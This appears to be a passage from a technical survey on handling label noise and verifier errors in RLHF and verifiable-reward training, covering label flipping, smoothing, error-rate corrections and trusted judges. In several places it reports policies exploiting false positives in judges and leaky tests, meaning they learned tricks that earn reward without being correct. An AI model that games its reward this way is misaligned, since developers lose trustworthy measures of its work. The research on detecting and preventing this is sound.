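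Annotators' pay can depend on the results of such checks. Liu, Wang and their team compare a bonus for passing a quality threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. They calculate how far each scheme falls short of what the company could achieve if it observed the annotator's care directly. With n checked labels, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√(n log n) for the threshold bonus and like 1/n for proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 would divide the shortfall by about 14 with the bonus and by 100 with proportional pay. These rates hold for large n, so they don't show which scheme is better with a few dozen checks.

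### Cleaning labels after collection

A developer can also look for bad labels without hiring anyone. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. They then calculated the preference strength of every pair, which is the average lead that the ten models gave to the chosen answer:

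$$\hat\mu_i=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_m(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]$$

About a quarter of the pairs had a negative strength, which means the models' average score for the rejected answer was higher, even though they had trained on the opposite label. To check the measure, the researchers had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. Its labels matched the originals for 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4 percent of those near zero, and 16.4 percent of the 500 with the lowest.

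The researchers also sorted the data by strength and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. Flipping the labels in the two weakest tenths made those pairs useful for training. Unlike deletion, flipping keeps the prompt and both answers.

Flipping helps only where more than half the labels are wrong. If GPT-4's choices are correct, flipping the 500 weakest pairs would raise label accuracy from 16 to 84 percent, while flipping the pairs near zero would lower it from 54 to 46 percent. For doubtful pairs, a softer label makes more sense. Label smoothing treats each label as if it had a small chance α of being wrong:

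$$\text{loss}=-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta)-\alpha\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Δ is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one in reward score. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the lead grows, whereas this one is lowest when the predicted probability is 1 − α. With α at 0.1, the loss starts to rise once the lead passes 2.2 points. Smoothing also helped with the strongest tenth of pairs, where a model trained on hard labels quickly learned superficial patterns.

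Wang, Zheng and their team report that reward models trained with these methods made RL more stable and improved its results. They tested the methods on the natural errors in HH-RLHF, which come from carelessness, taste and bias in unknown proportions. The methods could make a shared bias worse. If most labels favor long answers, all ten reward models will learn that preference, and a correct label that favors a short answer will look like a mistake. People could recheck a sample of the pairs before the developer flips any labels. They could also concentrate on pairs that score near zero, where the models are least certain, and leave the clear cases to AI labelers. Developers already combine human and AI labels, although Lambert notes that the balance used for the latest models is unknown.

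When a dataset includes several votes per pair, a developer can give disputed pairs less weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues do this with the reliability scores they estimate for each annotator. They drop likely ties and measure how strongly the reliable annotators agree on each remaining pair. If P is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one answer, the agreement s and the pair's weight in the DPO loss are

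$$s=1+P\log_2 P+(1-P)\log_2(1-P),\qquad \text{weight}=\tfrac12\big(1+\tanh(s/\lambda)\big)$$

where λ controls how sharply the weight rises. With equally reliable annotators, s is 0.03 for a three-to-two vote, 0.28 for a four-to-one vote and 1 for a unanimous vote. With λ at 0.5, the weights are 0.53, 0.75 and 0.98. The weight never falls below one half, so the method is gentler than dropping disputed pairs.

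Huang, Zong and colleagues report better results than with standard preference training. They too worked with natural disagreement, which includes both careless votes and votes that reflect unusual tastes.

### Correcting the update for known error rates

If a developer knows a verifier's error rates, it may be possible to leave the verifier alone and correct the training update. Cai and colleagues developed two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces each reward r with an estimate of the true reward:

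$$\hat r=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}}$$

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the update from each accepted answer by FNR and the update from each rejected answer by FNR − 1. The table shows both corrections for a verifier with a 10 percent false-positive rate and a 20 percent false-negative rate.

| | Accepted answer | Rejected answer | Average for correct answers | Average for wrong answers |
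|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Backward | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.00 | −0.70 |

The backward correction restores the true averages of 1 and 0, but dividing by J increases the variance of the rewards. The J of 0.7 here roughly doubles the variance, and a J of 0.2 would multiply it by 25. The forward correction avoids that division. On average, it has no direct effect on correct answers and lowers the probability of wrong ones, which makes correct answers more probable because the probabilities must add up to 1.

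GRPO's normalization would cancel both corrections, because each one only rescales the reward or shifts it by a constant. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalization and use the corrected values directly as coefficients.

The forward correction was tested on errors that a rule-based checker actually made, mostly correct answers marked wrong (false negatives). A small language model called TinyV rechecked about a tenth of the rejected answers, and the results gave a running estimate of the false-negative rate. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

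| Policy | Before training | Rule alone | Rule with rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the rule alone and needed only 8,255 calls to TinyV in the smallest Qwen run. With eight attempts per problem, it did better than the rule on two policies and slightly worse on the other two.

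The corrections helped more when the errors were artificial. In one test, the verifier accepted 20 percent of wrong answers and rejected 5 or 45 percent of correct ones, depending on their format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6 percent without correction, 31.2 percent with the backward correction and 31.9 percent with the forward one. The forward correction worked about as well when the researchers gave it a slightly wrong error rate, but the backward correction did worse when they overestimated the errors.

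These gains may not come from correcting errors. In the table of averages, correct answers receive 0.70 more reward than wrong ones, both with no correction and with the forward correction. When J is positive, the update points in the right direction despite random errors, even without correction, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the constant can still matter with small groups, clipping and a KL penalty.

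Removing GRPO's normalization may also account for some of the gain. When a verifier rejects every answer in a group, GRPO makes no update from that group, but the forward correction lowers the probability of all the answers. The uncorrected policy in the format test also finished below its untrained score of 20.3, even though J was positive for both kinds of format, so comparing against it may exaggerate the correction's benefit. Training on error-free rewards with the same fixed coefficients would help show how much of the gain comes from the change in algorithm.

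### Why corrections fail on wrong answer keys

Both corrections assume that every correct answer has the same chance of rejection. Wrong answer keys break this assumption because their errors depend on the question. Suppose half the questions have correct keys and half have a common mistake as the key. The forward correction might multiply updates from accepted answers by 0.5 and from rejected ones by −0.5. On the faulty questions, it would still make the common mistake more probable and the correct answer less probable. To fix the update, a developer would need to know which questions are faulty, and could then correct or drop those questions instead.

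Zhu and Kang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a dataset in which half the answer keys were wrong. They compared plain GRPO with five other algorithms: the forward correction, Dr. GRPO, DAPO, truncated importance sampling (which corrects for differences between the systems that generate and train on rollouts) and SAPO (which replaces clipping with a softer limit). They gave the forward correction the true error rate, which a developer wouldn't normally have. No algorithm beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the tests, and all of them finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct keys.

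Human errors gave a similar result. On the 600 database items from BIRD, policies trained with the forward correction remained 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected items. For one model, the forward correction performed significantly worse than plain GRPO.

The forward correction may have failed for a technical reason. Zhu and Kang report using GRPO's advantage calculation with every algorithm in the mathematics experiment. If they applied it after the forward correction, it would have canceled the correction. The other four algorithms don't have this problem, and even a perfect implementation couldn't distinguish the faulty questions from the sound ones. Correcting the BIRD items by hand helped every model, but two people had to work on each item.

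### Adding a checker or repairing the tests

A rule-based checker that rejects too many correct answers needs a second opinion only on its rejections. Gupta and Joshi collected results for this approach and for several other repairs:

| Method | Kind of error in the test | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyV rechecks rejected answers | Systematic false negatives | Policy gains 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% more time per step |
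| Hybrid checker, a rule followed by a language model | Systematic false negatives | Policy gains 2.3 points | 25.7% more training time |
| Judge fine-tuned on known tricks | Exploitable false positives | Average false positives per run fall from 655 to 42 | New tricks still fool it 8.75 to 31% of the time |
| Repair of the 18 leakiest test suites | Systematic false positives that the policy didn't exploit | About half the expected false positives disappear | 16 sample programs per task to find the leaks |
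| Trusted judge every 10 steps | Exploitable false positives that cause a plateau | The plateau becomes a delay | Trusted verdicts on 10% of steps |
| Trusted judge every 2 steps | Exploitable false positives that cause a collapse | The policy doesn't collapse | Trusted verdicts on 50% of steps |

Rechecking rejected answers reduces false negatives, but it can't remove false positives and may add more. The rule-based checker audited on MATH-500 has a J of 0.90. If the language-model judge audited on the same test reviewed every rejection and its error rates stayed the same, false negatives would fall from 10.4 to 1.7 percent, but false positives would rise from zero to 33.6 percent, and J would drop to 0.65. The judge would raise J only if it accepted fewer than 9 percent of wrong answers. If the rule-based checker rejected half of correct answers, as some do in science, that limit on the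 judge's false positives would be about 42 percent.

This calculation may partly explain why the two sets of results for TinyV differ. Rechecks alone lowered the average score of three of the four policies in Cai and colleagues' study, but raised scores in the study that Gupta and Joshi cite. Cai's team rechecked only about a tenth of the rejections, so most of the false negatives remained. TinyV's own false-positive rate would help explain the rest, but Gupta and Joshi note that the original study doesn't report it.

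With the fine-tuned judge, none of the eight collapses that false positives had caused in earlier runs happened again. However, the test covered only one combination of policy and judge, and because the judge still has weaknesses, a developer would probably have to keep looking for new tricks that fool it.

Repairing tests can be cheap. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated system repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for a total of $3.60 and ran each repair to check it. This check is necessary because 61.9 percent of the new tests that language models wrote rejected the known correct solution. Repairing leaky test suites showed that a better verifier doesn't always produce a better policy. The leaky tests had inflated the training reward but hadn't affected accuracy on new problems.

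In Egashira's arithmetic tasks, periodically using a trusted judge worked against the most damaging errors, although the policy kept producing the phrase that triggered the error. This method is expensive because it needs many trusted verdicts. In a run of 500 steps with 1,000 rollouts each, using the judge every 10 steps would take 50,000 verdicts, and using it every other step would take 250,000. Perfect verdicts cost almost nothing for arithmetic, but each verdict on a medical answer or a long program might require an expert.

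### More pairs or better labels

A developer with a fixed budget can label many pairs once or fewer pairs several times. The better choice depends on how much each pair costs to produce before labeling. Suppose labels are right 82.7 percent of the time, the accuracy implied by 71.4 percent agreement if errors are random and all pairs are equally difficult. Errors are then equally common in both directions, so J is 2 × 0.827 − 1, or 0.654.

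The information in a dataset is then roughly proportional to nJ², where n is the number of pairs. The signal grows in proportion to nJ and random variation in proportion to √n, so the ratio between them is proportional to J√n. If J halves, a developer needs four times as many pairs for the same precision.

One label per pair gives a J² of 0.43. The majority of three labels is right 92.1 percent of the time, which gives a J² of 0.71. If producing a pair costs as much as c labels, the total cost per pair is c + 1 with one label and c + 3 with three. Three labels are the better choice when

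$$\frac{0.71}{c+3}>\frac{0.43}{c+1},\qquad\text{or}\qquad c>2.1$$

The table shows what a budget equal to the price of 12,000 labels would buy. Information is the number of pairs times J².

| Cost of producing a pair, in labels | Pairs with one label | Information | Pairs with three labels | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 5,130 | 4,000 | 2,830 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 2,570 | 3,000 | 2,120 |
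| 2 | 4,000 | 1,710 | 2,400 | 1,700 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 860 | 1,500 | 1,060 |
| 10 | 1,091 | 470 | 923 | 650 |

Labeling new pairs is much better value than repeating labels when a model can write both answers to an existing prompt for almost nothing. Repeated labels make more sense when an expert has to write each prompt, or when each answer requires an expensive experiment. This calculation leaves out the variety that new pairs add, so the real threshold for repeating labels is probably somewhat higher.

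A developer can save money by asking for a third label only when the first two disagree. The majority label is the same as it would be with three labels every time, but the average number of labels per pair falls from 3 to 2.29. With this saving, repeated labeling becomes the better choice once a pair costs about as much as one label.

Extra labels do not correct systematic errors. They add nothing on pairs where annotators can only guess, and they do harm where annotators share a bias. When each annotator picks the better answer in only 20 percent of misleading pairs, J for those pairs is −0.60 with one label and −0.79 with a majority of three. J² rises from 0.36 to 0.63, but the additional information trains the reward model to prefer the wrong answer. The money would be better spent on finding the bias and changing the instructions, or on hiring annotators who don't share it.
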